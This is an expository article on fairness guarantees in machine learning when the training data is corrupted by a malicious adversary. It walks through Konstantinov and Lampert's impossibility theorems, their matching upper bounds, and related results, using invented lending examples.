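# Nikola Konstantinov on fairness guarantees when training data is corrupted, including FLEA

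## What does it mean to learn a fair classifier from corrupted data?

Fairness-aware learning is the part of machine learning that tries to build classifiers that do not discriminate against groups of people. A classifier is a rule that answers yes or no, written 1 or 0, to a question such as whether to approve a loan or invite an applicant to an interview. A program usually derives this rule from past cases, called the training data. If the program optimizes only for accuracy, the resulting rule can easily treat one group much worse than another, so researchers have developed many methods that limit some measure of unfairness as well as the error rate.

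These methods are vulnerable to corrupted data because they measure fairness on the training data. If part of that data was altered or was wrong from the start, an unfair classifier can look fair, and the method will accept it. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, produced this effect deliberately by adding a small share of harmful examples to the training data of models that had to satisfy a fairness constraint. The models satisfied the constraint on the training data but still discriminated on clean test data, in some cases more than models with no fairness constraint.

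Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that no method can rule this out in general when it learns from a single dataset. In *FLEA*, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) recover a guarantee for data that comes from several suppliers, more than half of them reliable. Nikola Konstantinov did the single-dataset work as a doctoral student in Christoph Lampert's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), and worked on FLEA partly there and partly as a postdoctoral fellow at the ETH AI Center in Zurich. Konstantinov now leads the machine learning group at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia.

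### Learning from clean data

Every case in this theory has three parts: the features X that the classifier sees, such as income and past debts; the protected attribute A, meaning the group membership (gender, for instance) by which the classifier should not discriminate; and the correct answer Y. Cases come from a population whose make-up nobody knows. The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers from which a learning method must choose, and a learner is any procedure that takes a dataset and returns a classifier from that set. "Any" is meant broadly. A learner may clean the data first, or adjust the classifier afterwards, and it may take as long as it likes to compute. The risk of a classifier h is the probability that it errs on a new, uncorrupted case:

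risk(h) = Pr(h(X) ≠ Y)

The usual standard for a learner is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined in 1984. For any small margin ε and small failure probability δ, a PAC learner must, given enough examples, return with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier whose risk exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most ε. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ but not on the population, so the guarantee holds even for populations the designer did not anticipate.

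With clean data this is easier than it sounds. Suppose a bank has 1,000 candidate rules and wants, with 95% probability, one whose risk is within 0.05 of the best. A standard calculation shows that about 8,500 examples are enough. With that many, every rule's error rate on the file is very likely to be within 0.025 of its true risk. If so, the rule with the fewest errors on the file is at most 0.05 worse than the best rule.

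Many useful classes are infinite, such as the class of all income thresholds, so counting their classifiers doesn't help. The VC dimension replaces the count with the size of the largest set of cases that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t" have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can be chosen to approve or reject any single applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have VC dimension 3. If a class has finite VC dimension d, a learner that minimises errors on n clean examples comes within roughly √(d/n) of the best risk in the class, ignoring constants and logarithms, and this gap shrinks to zero as n grows.

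All of this rests on the file resembling the population.

### Two measures of unfairness

Konstantinov and Lampert work with two groups. For demographic parity they let A = 0 stand for the smaller group, and the minority share P₀ is the fraction of the population in it. They use two common measures of unfairness, and leave the choice between them to whoever knows the application. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups in the rate of yes answers:

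|Pr(h(X) = 1 given A = 0) − Pr(h(X) = 1 given A = 1)|

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose correct answer is yes:

|Pr(h(X) = 1 given A = 0 and Y = 1) − Pr(h(X) = 1 given A = 1 and Y = 1)|

Equal opportunity makes sense only where yes is the answer people want, as with a job or a loan.

An invented lending example shows how the two can differ. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 belong to a minority, so P₀ is 10%. The correct decision is to approve applicants who would repay. A classifier makes the following decisions.

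| Invented figures | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Would repay | 540 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 486 | 40 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 54 | 5 |
| All approved | 540 | 45 |

The approval rates are 60% (540/900) and 45% (45/100), so the demographic parity gap is 15 percentage points. Among those who would repay, the rates are 90% (486/540) and 80% (40/50), so the equal opportunity gap is 10 points. The classifier turns down 64 people who would repay and approves 59 who would not, so its risk is 12.3%.

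A perfect classifier, which approves exactly the people who would repay, has an equal opportunity gap of zero. Its demographic parity gap is still 10 points, because 60% of the majority and only 50% of the minority would repay. A classifier can therefore satisfy equal opportunity without losing accuracy in cases where demographic parity may require it to be less accurate.

Fairness alone is also too easy a target, since a classifier that approves everybody has no gap of either kind but a risk of 41%. The learner has to keep both risk and unfairness low, and Konstantinov and Lampert score this in two ways. One is to choose a weight λ for unfairness and compute risk + λ × gap. With λ = 1 and the demographic parity gap, the classifier in the table scores 0.273, which is better than the approve-everybody rule's 0.41. With λ = 2 it scores 0.423, which is worse. The ranking can therefore depend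 on λ, which is an input to the theory and partly a legal and ethical choice.

The other way measures risk and unfairness separately and compares the returned classifier with a better one in the same class. Excess unfairness is how much larger the returned classifier's gap is than the better classifier's. If the bank's hypothesis class also contained a rule with the same 12.3% risk and a demographic parity gap of 5 points, a learner that returned the rule in the table would have an excess unfairness of 10 points. The comparison is used because a learner should not be penalized for a gap that no acceptable classifier in its class could avoid.

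### The malicious adversary

To reason about bad data in general, Konstantinov and Lampert imagine an opponent who tampers with the training set. This model goes back to Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985). Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, later worked out much of what it implies for accuracy.

1. A clean dataset of n examples comes from the population, each example drawn independently.
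2. A separate random draw for each example marks it with probability α, the corruption rate. The draws take no account of what the example contains.
3. The malicious adversary replaces the marked examples with anything at all: invented features, false group membership, wrong answers. The unmarked examples stay as they were.
4. The learner receives the resulting dataset, which is the same size as the clean one and carries no marks, and returns a classifier.

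The adversary knows the population, the clean data and the learner's whole procedure, and has unlimited computing power, while the learner has only the dataset it is given. Risk and both gaps are still measured on the uncorrupted population, because the classifier will make its decisions there. The corruption rate must stay below one half because, as Kearns and Li note, at one half the labels are no better than coin flips and no algorithm can learn from them.

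Suppose the invented bank's training file looks exactly like the table, α is 4%, and the adversary wants the bank to adopt the unfair classifier. The draws mark about 40 records, on average 36 from the majority and 4 from the minority. The adversary replaces all 40 with fictitious minority applicants whom the classifier approves and whom the file lists as having repaid. The file now holds about 136 minority applicants, and the classifier approves about 83 of them, or 61%. The majority's rate is still 60%. Measured on the file, the demographic parity gap is about 1 point, when it is really 15. The equal opportunity gap also falls to about 1 point, from 10, and the error rate looks slightly better, at 11.8%, because the classifier's decision matches the recorded outcome for every fictitious applicant. The only trace is that the minority makes up 13.6% of the file instead of 10%. A bank that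 knew the true share could notice this, but the learner in this model has no such outside knowledge.

Forty records are enough because the minority had only a hundred to begin with.

The adversary can corrupt only a random subset of the examples, whereas a stronger adversary could also choose which examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the now usual terms, calling the first kind of corruption malicious noise and the second nasty noise. Konstantinov and Lampert chose the weaker adversary because it is enough to prove their impossibility results, which therefore also hold against the stronger one.

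### Why plan for the worst case

Most bad data arises without malicious intent. Surveys and online polls supply demographic data that is expensive to check, crowdsourced labels contain both honest and deliberate mistakes, and records of past human decisions reflect past prejudice. It may therefore seem odd to model all this corruption as the work of an all-knowing adversary.

Kearns and Li gave the basic reason for assuming a malicious adversary. PAC learning is strong because it assumes nothing about the population, and it would make little sense to give that up by assuming that errors have some convenient form. Their own examples were an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable transmission equipment, which are not hostile but can corrupt data unpredictably. A learner with a guarantee against the malicious adversary is protected against anything the adversary could have done, including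 typing errors, a batch of responses from a biased survey, and sabotage, and nobody has to find out which of these happened. A method that handles only wrong labels, or only wrong group membership, is safe only if the other columns are sound, and someone has to know that they are.

The protection is limited because it assumes random marking. If a clerk garbles 40 of the bank's records, all from minority applicants, the errors affect 4% of the file but 40% of the minority records. Random marking at 4% would expose only about 4 of the 100 minority records, so a guarantee against the malicious adversary at α = 4% does not cover this case. Errors that cluster in one group are a familiar problem in real data, so this limit matters to anyone relying on such a guarantee.

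The order in which the learner, population and adversary are chosen also matters. A positive guarantee requires a single learner, fixed in advance, that succeeds with high probability for every population and every adversary of the given power. An impossibility result shows that every learner fails for some population and some adversary, which may be tailored to that learner. Both results concern the worst case rather than a typical dataset. A learner without a worst-case guarantee may do well on most datasets, but its user cannot tell from the data alone whether a given dataset is one of them.

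Experiments had already shown that poisoned training data can make classifiers less fair. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) designed training points to widen disparities between groups without much loss of overall accuracy, and tested them on synthetic data and a recidivism dataset of more than 6,000 people. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) worsened both demographic parity and equal opportunity in tests on credit, recidivism and drug-use data. Like Chang and colleagues, both groups attacked particular learners that minimise error on the training data, so their results left open whether some other learner, perhaps one not yet invented, could withstand every such attack.

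## Why can corrupted data force any learner to be unfair?

No learner can withstand every such attack. Konstantinov and Lampert prove this by constructing a case in which the corrupted dataset fits two populations equally well, but the classifier that suits one discriminates needlessly in the other. The learner has only the dataset, so it cannot determine which population the data came from, even if the dataset is larger.

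Their Theorem 1 states the result for demographic parity. Take any corruption rate α below one half and any minority share P₀ up to one half, and write P₁ for the majority share, 1 − P₀. There is then a finite hypothesis class on which every learner fails in the following sense. For some population with that minority share, and some malicious adversary, the learner has a probability of at least 1/2 of returning a classifier that is worse than another member of the class, h*, by at least these amounts:

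excess risk ≥ min{α/(1−α), 2P₀P₁}

excess unfairness ≥ min{α/(2P₀P₁(1−α)), 1}

Excess risk is how much more often the returned classifier errs than h* does. Neither formula depends on the number of examples. With 5% corruption and a 10% minority, the excess risk is at least 0.053 and the excess unfairness is simultaneously at least 0.29.

### One file, two populations

The proof needs only four kinds of case and two classifiers. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank knows only which of four districts each applicant lives in. The two populations match in North and South and differ in East and West. The table shows 3,800 applicants, in the proportions the proof requires for 5% corruption and a 10% minority.

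| District | Applicants | Population E | Population W |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,320 | majority, would repay | majority, would repay |
| South | 280 | minority, would not repay | minority, would not repay |
| East | 100 | minority, would repay | majority, would not repay |
| West | 100 | majority, would not repay | minority, would repay |

The hypothesis class contains two rules. Both approve North and turn down South. The East rule also approves East, and the West rule also approves West.

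In Population E, the East rule makes no mistakes. It approves 100 of the 380 minority applicants (26%) and 3,320 of the 3,420 majority applicants (97%), a demographic parity gap of 0.71. The West rule is wrong about everyone in East and West, so its risk is 200/3,800, or 0.053. It approves all of the majority and none of the minority, so its gap is 1. A learner that returns the West rule for Population E has an excess risk of 0.053 and an excess unfairness of 0.29, the figures in the theorem. In Population W, the figures for the two rules are reversed.

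The adversary now corrupts a training file of 4,000 records. Random draws mark about 200 of them and leave about 3,800 in the proportions of the table. If the true population is E, the adversary tosses a fair coin for each marked record and replaces it with either a majority applicant from East who did not repay or a minority applicant from West who repaid. Both kinds of applicant exist in Population W but not in Population E. If the true population is W, the adversary instead inserts the East and West applicants of Population E. In both cases, the file has the following contents on average:

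| District | Group and outcome | Records |
|---|---|---|
| North | majority, repaid | 3,320 |
| South | minority, did not repay | 280 |
| East | minority, repaid | 100 |
| East | majority, did not repay | 100 |
| West | minority, repaid | 100 |
| West | majority, did not repay | 100 |

The match is exact, not just on average, because each record is drawn independently with the same probabilities under both populations. On the average file, the two rules also tie on every measure the learner could compute. Each gets 200 records wrong, or 5%, and has a measured parity gap of about 0.76.

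Let q be the probability that a given learner returns the West rule from such a file. Since the files have the same distribution under both populations, q is the same under both. If q is at least 1/2, the learner fails with probability q in Population E. If q is below 1/2, it fails with probability 1 − q in Population W. Every learner therefore fails at least half the time in one of the two populations, which completes the proof for these values of α and P₀.

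A failure probability of 1/2 is more than enough to rule out PAC learning, which requires a learner to make that probability as small as the user chooses. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest that a finer analysis might yield a larger constant. That would require a different construction, because a learner that ignores the training data and tosses a coin fails exactly half the time in this one.

With four million records, the bank could estimate more precisely the share of East records that are majority applicants who did not repay, but that share is half under both populations. In the earlier lending example, a bank that knew the true minority share could have noticed the tampering. Here that knowledge would not help it tell the populations apart, because the minority makes up 12% of the file instead of 10% under both. Even a bank that knew α, the adversary's method and the full description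 of both populations could not tell which population was the true one. It could if it had one East or West record that it knew to be genuine.

The adversary uses very little of the power that the model grants it. It does no heavy computation, never looks at the unmarked records, and needs to know only which population is the true one. The learner's design matters only to the choice between E and W. The result therefore doesn't require an implausibly clever opponent, but it does require errors in exactly the pattern that confuses these two populations, which ordinary carelessness would rarely produce.

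Kearns and Li devised this style of proof, the method of induced distributions, for accuracy alone. An induced distribution is the one the learner samples from after the adversary has corrupted the population's data, and the method is to find different populations whose induced distributions are the same. They too used two classifiers and four cases: one that both classifiers accept, one that both reject, and two on which they disagree in opposite ways. They showed that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the corruption rate is below ε/(1+ε), so 90% accuracy requires a corruption rate below about 9%. Solving for the error in terms of the corruption rate α gives the α/(1−α) in Theorem 1. The accuracy limit applies to every class that contains such a pair of classifiers, including nearly every class of practical interest. Konstantinov and Lampert added group membership to the four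 cases, so that a wrong guess reduces fairness as well as accuracy.

### Why the harm grows as the minority shrinks

In the example the fairness cost is more than five times the accuracy cost. Replacing the East rule with the West rule in Population E takes approval away from 100 of 380 minority applicants, which lowers the minority's rate by 26 percentage points. It also grants approval to 100 of 3,420 majority applicants and raises their rate by 3 points. The gap widens by the sum, 29 points. In general each disputed district holds a fraction α/(2(1−α)) of the population, so the sum is

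α/(2(1−α)P₀) + α/(2(1−α)P₁) = α/(2P₀P₁(1−α))

The size of the disputed districts depends on the corruption rate, not on the size of the groups, so the same 100 people make up a larger share of a smaller group. The next table keeps α at 5% and varies the minority share.

| Minority share P₀ | Gap of the better rule | Gap of the worse rule | Excess unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 1 | 0.11 |
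| 20% | 0.84 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2.7% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The excess risk is about 0.053 in every row. For small minorities, halving the minority share roughly doubles the excess unfairness, until it reaches its maximum of 1. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that the harm can always be kept to this level, up to constant factors.

Once α/(1−α) exceeds 2P₀P₁, the adversary has more marked records than it needs and leaves some unchanged, a technique Kearns and Li had already used. The threshold is about 15% corruption for a 10% minority, and 5% corruption for a minority of about 2.7%. Above this threshold, the better rule is perfectly accurate and approves both groups at the same rate, while the worse rule approves the whole majority and none of the minority.

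### How far the theorem reaches

The second column of the table shows that the better rule is itself very unfair in most rows. With a 10% minority and 5% corruption, the learner misses a classifier with a gap of 0.71 and returns one with a gap of 1. Nobody who cared about demographic parity would accept even a gap of 0.71. So when corruption is small compared with the minority share, the proof of Theorem 1 shows only that a bad outcome can get worse. The bottom row of the table and the equal opportunity version below show cases where corruption keeps the learner from finding a fair classifier.

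The prover also chooses the class, because the result cannot hold for every class. If the bank's class also contained the rule "approve everybody" or "reject everybody", a learner could always return that rule without reading the file. Neither rule has a gap of either kind, so no one could prove that corruption forces excess unfairness for that class.

Approving everybody is perfectly fair, and although such fairness is useless on its own, the rule is surprisingly competitive in this example. Its risk is 0.10 in both populations, because 380 of the 3,800 applicants would not repay. If the bank scores classifiers by risk + λ × gap, with lower scores being better, the better of the two original rules scores 0.71λ. The constant rule scores 0.10, which is lower for every λ above about 0.14. A bank that gave fairness even moderate weight could avoid this particular problem by adding the constant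 rule to its class, but it would then lend to everyone who applies.

Theorem 1 rules out a single learner with a guarantee for all finite classes. Such a learner exists when the data is clean and accuracy is the only aim, but not when the data is corrupted and the model must also be fair. The theorem leaves open whether the class that a given bank uses is one where the guarantee fails. *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021), a shorter workshop version of the same work, makes a broader claim in its abstract, that the results indicate no algorithm can recover a fair model once part of the data can be arbitrarily manipulated. The theorem in the body of the paper is only about some finite class. It also covers only learners that must return a member of the class. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious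 Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) lifts this restriction by allowing randomized classifiers.

According to *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), every learning procedure performs unequally across groups on some population, even when the data are clean and a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. This limit comes from the randomness of a finite sample, whereas the limit from corruption in Theorem 1 remains at any sample size.

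### Unfairness without a loss of accuracy

In the example so far, a wrong guess leaves a trail. If the bank adopts the West rule in Population E, it lends to 100 people who do not repay, whereas the East rule would have produced no defaults at all. Someone would probably look into it. Theorem 3 removes this warning sign. For some finite class, again with probability at least 1/2, any learner returns a classifier with the lowest risk in the class and

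excess unfairness ≥ min{α/(2P₀), 1}

For 5% corruption and a 10% minority, this bound is 0.25. The proof in the appendix gives the same slightly larger bound as Theorem 1, which is 0.29 in this case.

The construction now assumes that everybody in East and West would repay, and leaves the four districts otherwise unchanged. East applicants still belong to the minority and West applicants to the majority in Population E, and the reverse is true in Population W. Each rule now turns down 100 people who would have repaid, so each has a risk of 0.026 in both populations. The parity gaps are still 0.71 for one rule and 1 for the other.

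The adversary fills the marked places with East and West applicants who repaid but belong to the wrong group for the true population. In the resulting file, each disputed district is half minority and half majority, whichever population is the true one. Only the group membership is wrong in the inserted records. Each has a real district and the correct outcome for that district, so checking the repayment column against reality would find no errors.

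The bank would also learn little from using the classifier. Under either rule, every borrower repays, and the people wrongly turned down never get a loan, so they can't show that they would have repaid. Even if the bank found out about them, it would count the same number of mistakes under both rules. The rules differ in whom they wrongly turn down, but many systems do not collect group membership when they make decisions, for privacy reasons. Konstantinov and Lampert warn that such a bias could persist for a long time and affect later decisions. An audit with reliable group data would expose it immediately, since the West rule approves nobody from the minority in Population E.

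Having the lowest risk in the class means little here, because the class contains only two classifiers and they are equally accurate. A rule that approved North, East and West would make no mistakes in either population, but the prover left it out of the class. The learner therefore cannot use accuracy to choose between the two classifiers, and the corruption destroys the only information that could help. Real classes often contain many classifiers of nearly equal accuracy, so the situation is less artificial than the four-district example suggests. The attack in *Adversarial Bias* (2025) has a similar aim in practice, using a small share of crafted training points to harm a protected group while largely preserving the model's overall performance.

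### The equal opportunity versions

Theorems 2 and 4 extend the two results to equal opportunity, which compares only people whose correct answer is yes, so the relevant group sizes count only those people. Let P₁₀ be the fraction of the whole population that belongs to group 0 and should receive a yes, and P₁₁ the same fraction for group 1, with the groups numbered so that P₁₀ is the smaller. The constructions add a fifth kind of case for people whose correct answer is no.

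Theorem 2 corresponds to Theorem 1. With probability at least 1/2, the learner's classifier is worse than h* by at least

excess risk ≥ min{α/(1−α), 2P₁₀, 2(1−P₁₀−P₁₁)}

excess unfairness ≥ min{α/(2(1−α)P₁₀), 1, (1−P₁₀−P₁₁)/P₁₀}

Of the 1,000 applicants in the previous section's lending table, 50 in the minority and 540 in the majority would repay, so P₁₀ is 0.05 and P₁₁ is 0.54. At 5% corruption, the excess risk is at least 0.053 and the excess unfairness at least 0.53. In this construction, h* makes no mistakes and has an equal opportunity gap of zero, but the learner returns a classifier that turns down more than half of the minority applicants who would repay. This is more troubling than the parity example, and it needs no more corruption. A group can therefore be vulnerable without being especially small, if yes is the correct answer for few of its members.

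Theorem 4 corresponds to Theorem 3: the returned classifier has the lowest risk in its class, and

excess unfairness ≥ min{α/(2(1−α)P₁₀) × (1 − P₁₀/P₁₁), 1 − P₁₀/P₁₁}

With the same figures the bound is 0.48. The extra factor, 1 − P₁₀/P₁₁, arises because h* is no longer perfectly fair. To match the worse classifier's accuracy exactly, h* has to turn down the same number of deserving people, all from the larger group. That gives h* a fairness gap of about 0.05 here, which is subtracted from the excess. When the smaller group has far fewer deserving members than the larger one, the factor is close to 1 and makes little difference. When the two numbers are equal, the factor is zero and the theorem no longer guarantees any excess unfairness. Konstantinov and Lampert believe the factor is an artefact of their proof and not a real protection for groups of equal size, but they have no construction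 that avoids it.

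## How well can a learner do with one corrupted dataset?

A learner can keep the harm within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum, and it needs no defence against the adversary to do so. Konstantinov and Lampert prove this for a learner that treats the corrupted file as if it were clean. For every classifier in the class, it computes

error rate on the file + λ × gap on the file

and returns the classifier with the lowest total. Theorem 5 covers the demographic parity gap. It holds for any class of finite VC dimension d, any population and any malicious adversary. With a probability as close to 1 as the user chooses, the returned classifier's true score, risk + λ × gap, exceeds the best in the class by at most

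3α + 2λΔ + sampling error, where Δ = 2α/(P₀/3 + α)

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sampling error is √(d/n) + λ√(d/(P₀n)), which shrinks to zero as the file grows. The second term depends on P₀n, roughly the number of minority records, because the learner can estimate the minority's approval rate only from those records. On a large file, the remaining loss is at most a constant multiple of α + λα/P₀. Theorem 1 implies a lower bound of the same order, so no learner can improve on this simple one by more than a constant factor across all finite classes. Theorem 6 gives the same result for equal opportunity, with P₁₀ in place of P₀.

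A method that removes suspicious records may still do much better against less carefully designed corruption. Finding the classifier with the lowest total can also be very slow.

### Why the harm stops at order α/P₀

In the lending example, the 40 fictitious applicants made up 29% of the file's minority records (40/136), so they could shift any classifier's measured minority approval rate by at most 29 percentage points. The actual shift was 16 points because the classifier approved 45% of the genuine minority applicants.

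If a group has C genuine and B altered records, its measured rate differs from the rate among the genuine records by at most B/(C + B). The file has about αn altered records and (1−α)P₀n genuine minority records, so this bound is of order α/P₀ for the minority group. Lemma 1 shows that, on a large enough file, the two groups' shifts very likely sum to less than Δ for every classifier at once. Theorem 5 has a factor of 2 in front of Δ because the adversary can make the best classifier look worse and another one look better.

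### A learner that keeps accuracy and fairness apart

Konstantinov and Lampert also propose a learner with two thresholds for users who may not want to choose a λ. It makes one list of the classifiers whose error rate on the file is within about 3α of the lowest, and another of those whose measured gap is within about 2Δ of the lowest. Both thresholds include a margin for sampling error. The learner returns any classifier that is on both lists, or an arbitrary classifier if none is on both. By Theorem 7, its excess risk is very likely at most 6α and its excess unfairness at most 4Δ, apart from sampling error. Theorem 8 is the equal opportunity version.

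This learner has to know α and P₀ to set its thresholds. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating them by having a trusted authority check a small random part of the file, or by running an additional survey. The guarantee also requires a classifier that is best in its class for both accuracy and fairness. This is plausible under equal opportunity, since a perfectly accurate classifier has no gap, but it can easily fail under demographic parity. In the lending example, the perfect classifier has a gap of 10 points and the approve-everybody rule has none, so a class containing both has no classifier that is best on both counts. Theorem 9 reduces the number of examples needed for equal opportunity from order 1/α² to order 1/α when the class is finite and contains a perfectly accurate classifier.

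### How tight the bounds are

Konstantinov and Lampert call their lower and upper bounds tight up to constant factors, but the constants are large. The table compares Theorem 1 with the two-threshold learner's guarantee, assuming a 10% minority and unlimited examples.

| Corruption rate α | Lower bound on excess unfairness | Upper bound, 4Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.23 |
| 0.5% | 0.028 | 1.04 |
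| 5% | 0.29 | 4.8 |

At 0.1% corruption, the bounds differ by a factor of about 40. A gap cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The two-threshold learner has a meaningful fairness guarantee only if α is below P₀/21. For a 10% minority, that limit is just under 0.5%.

Part of the difference is slack in the proof, which allows for up to 1.5 times the expected number of altered records and as few as half the expected number of genuine ones. In a very large dataset, the actual numbers would be close to the expected ones. The largest possible shift at 0.1% corruption would then be about 0.010 instead of 0.058, and a learner with correspondingly tighter thresholds would have an upper bound of about 0.04. At 5% corruption, even this tighter bound would be above 1. The theorems establish how the harm grows with α and 1/P₀, but they don't give a bank with 5% bad data a usable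 fairness guarantee.

### Randomized classifiers

So far the learner has had to return a fixed rule from its class. Blum and colleagues let it return a partly random rule, and ask how much accuracy it loses to corruption if it must have no gap on its training data. From each classifier h they form new ones that follow h with probability 1 − p and otherwise accept the applicant with probability q, regardless of features. The values of p and q can differ between groups, so these classifiers need group membership as an input, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert's use only the other features.

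Suppose the bank's best rule approves 60% of each group. The adversary again controls 40 of 1,000 records, and replaces them with minority applicants whom the rule rejects. The rule's measured minority approval rate falls to 42%, so a fair rule seems to have an 18-point gap. A learner that requires a measured gap of zero must discard the rule, and the other rules in the class may be far less accurate.

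With randomization, the learner can keep most of the rule. It approves a random 31% of minority applicants and applies the rule to everyone else, which brings the measured rate back to 60%. The decision changes only for the randomly approved applicants whom the rule would have turned down. They make up about 12% of the minority and 1.2% of all applicants, so accuracy falls by at most 1.2 percentage points.

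The same repair works for smaller minorities. The adversary can distort a smaller group's rate more, so the random part has to be larger, but it also affects fewer people. These effects cancel, and the repaired rule differs from the original for at most 2α/(1−α) of the population. The loss is of order α, which is the best possible even without a fairness requirement. Other fairness requirements can be much more expensive:

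| Requirement | What it demands | Worst-case accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal rates of yes answers | order α |
| Calibration | In each group, predicted probabilities match actual frequencies | order α |
| Equal opportunity | Equal rates of yes answers among people who should get a yes | order √α |
| Equalized odds | The same, and also equal rates among people who should get a no | constant |
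| Predictive parity | Yes answers are equally often correct in both groups | constant |
| Minimax error | The worst-off group's error is as low as possible | constant |
| Parity calibration | Calibration, with equal shares of both groups at each predicted probability | constant |

Calibration is cheap because the learner can adjust each group's probabilities separately, so bad minority data need not affect the majority.

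For equal opportunity, suppose 1% of the data is corrupted, the minority is 10% of the population, and half of each group would repay. The adversary inserts minority applicants who would not repay but are recorded as having repaid. They make up about 17% of the minority's recorded repayers. A perfect classifier rejects all the inserted applicants, so its measured approval rate among repayers is 83% for the minority and 100% for the majority. In Blum and colleagues' construction, the false records look exactly like genuine minority non-repayers, so the learner cannot tell them apart. To make the measured rates equal, it can approve all the minority's non-repayers, which is wrong for 5% of the population, or reject 17% of the majority's repayers, which is wrong for 7.6%. The 1% corruption therefore lowers accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. A learner that tolerated a measured gap of 17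 points could keep the perfect classifier.

The constant losses for equalized odds and predictive parity arise when the minority is no larger than α. The adversary can then add a copy of every minority record with the opposite outcome, so on the corrupted data no classifier can separate the minority applicants who would repay from those who would not. Equalized odds forces the learner to be equally uninformative about the majority, with an error rate of 50% if half of the majority would repay.

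None of this contradicts Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems. Blum and colleagues assume that the class contains a perfectly fair classifier, while in the four-district example with 5% corruption and a 10% minority, the better rule had a gap of 0.71. More importantly, they require fairness only on the corrupted data. The repaired lending rule has no gap on that data, but among real applicants it approves 72% of the minority and 60% of the majority, a gap of 12 points. Their result is encouraging about how much accuracy is lost by imposing a fairness constraint, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting classifier is fair.

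Blum and colleagues also say the earlier theorems show a constant loss of accuracy for learners that must stay within the class. That is misleading, because the excess risk in Theorem 1 is at most α/(1−α). The loss is constant only in that more data does not reduce it.

Randomization can reduce the worst case for accuracy too. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that when some classifier in the class is perfectly accurate, the best achievable error under malicious noise falls from α/(1−α) to half of that if the learner may return a randomized classifier from outside the class. The four-district example suggests why. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the East and West rules, it misjudges about half the people in the disputed districts under either population, instead of risking misjudging all of them. The excess unfairness also halves,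 from 0.29 to about 0.15, but Blanc's theorem covers only accuracy and does not imply a comparable result for group gaps. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) identifies cases in which the best randomized fair classifier is more accurate than any deterministic fair one even on clean data.

### Other adversaries

Guarantees might be better if the adversary could change only group membership. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, study such an adversary, but let it choose which records to alter. They measure fairness by the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest. They also assume that the people the best fair classifier approves in each group make up at least a known share s of the whole population. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and the classifier approves half of it, s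 is 0.1.

Their learner minimises error on the corrupted dataset subject to a fairness constraint. It also rejects any classifier that approves too few people in some group, because a few altered records can double a very low approval rate. The resulting classifier's error is within about 2α of the best fair classifier's, and its fairness ratio falls short of the target by at most order α/s. If the minimum share is unknown, no learner can guarantee both useful accuracy and fairness for reasonably rich classes of classifiers, however small α is. Even when it is known, no learner can improve the fairness guarantee by more than a constant factor without giving up considerable accuracy.

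The penalty for small groups therefore remains even when the adversary can change only group membership. Konstantinov and Lampert point to earlier methods that recover a fair model when only the labels or only the group memberships are wrong, but many of these methods assume random errors.

*Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) studies how little an attacker has to change to make a learner return a chosen classifier. The attacker picks which records to corrupt and can change their outcomes and group membership, but not the other features. The learner returns the most accurate classifier among those with no equal opportunity gap on the corrupted data. In the original lending table, the classifier approves 40 of 50 minority repayers (80%) and 486 of 540 majority repayers (90%). Moving about five of the rejected minority repayers into the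 majority makes both rates roughly 89%, which hides the 10-point gap by changing 0.5% of the file. Jo and colleagues prove that the fewest changes that hide the target's gap are enough for the attack to succeed if the target is the single most accurate classifier in the class, so the attacker can make the learner return the classifier it would have chosen without the fairness constraint.

Konstantinov and Lampert leave open how much worse the fairness limits become under nasty noise, where the adversary chooses which records to corrupt and can change everything in them. Celis and colleagues extend their guarantee to nasty noise, so the loss can stay at order α/s under their assumption. For accuracy alone, Blanc shows that the best error for randomized classifiers rises from about α/2 to 3α/2.

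The problem also arises when a learner learns by choosing actions one at a time and observing a possibly corrupted reward for each. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives an algorithm for this setting that satisfies a fairness condition despite the corruption. The algorithm loses reward in proportion to the total corruption, and no algorithm that meets the condition can avoid this loss.

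### Trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that provably fair models may require strict data collection. Even a small set of verified records can help. The learner can use it in training, or the user can set it aside to check the finished classifier before deploying it. Konstantinov and Lampert cite experiments by Yuji Roh and colleagues in which a small trusted dataset improved fair learning from corrupted data.

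In the four-district example, the bank needs only one genuine East or West record. About 5% of applicants live in those districts, so a random sample of 56 verified applicants would include at least one East or West resident with 95% probability. Trusted records can help even without outcomes. Blanc shows that, when the adversary chooses which records to corrupt, a clean sample of features alone lowers the best achievable error from 3α/2 to α.

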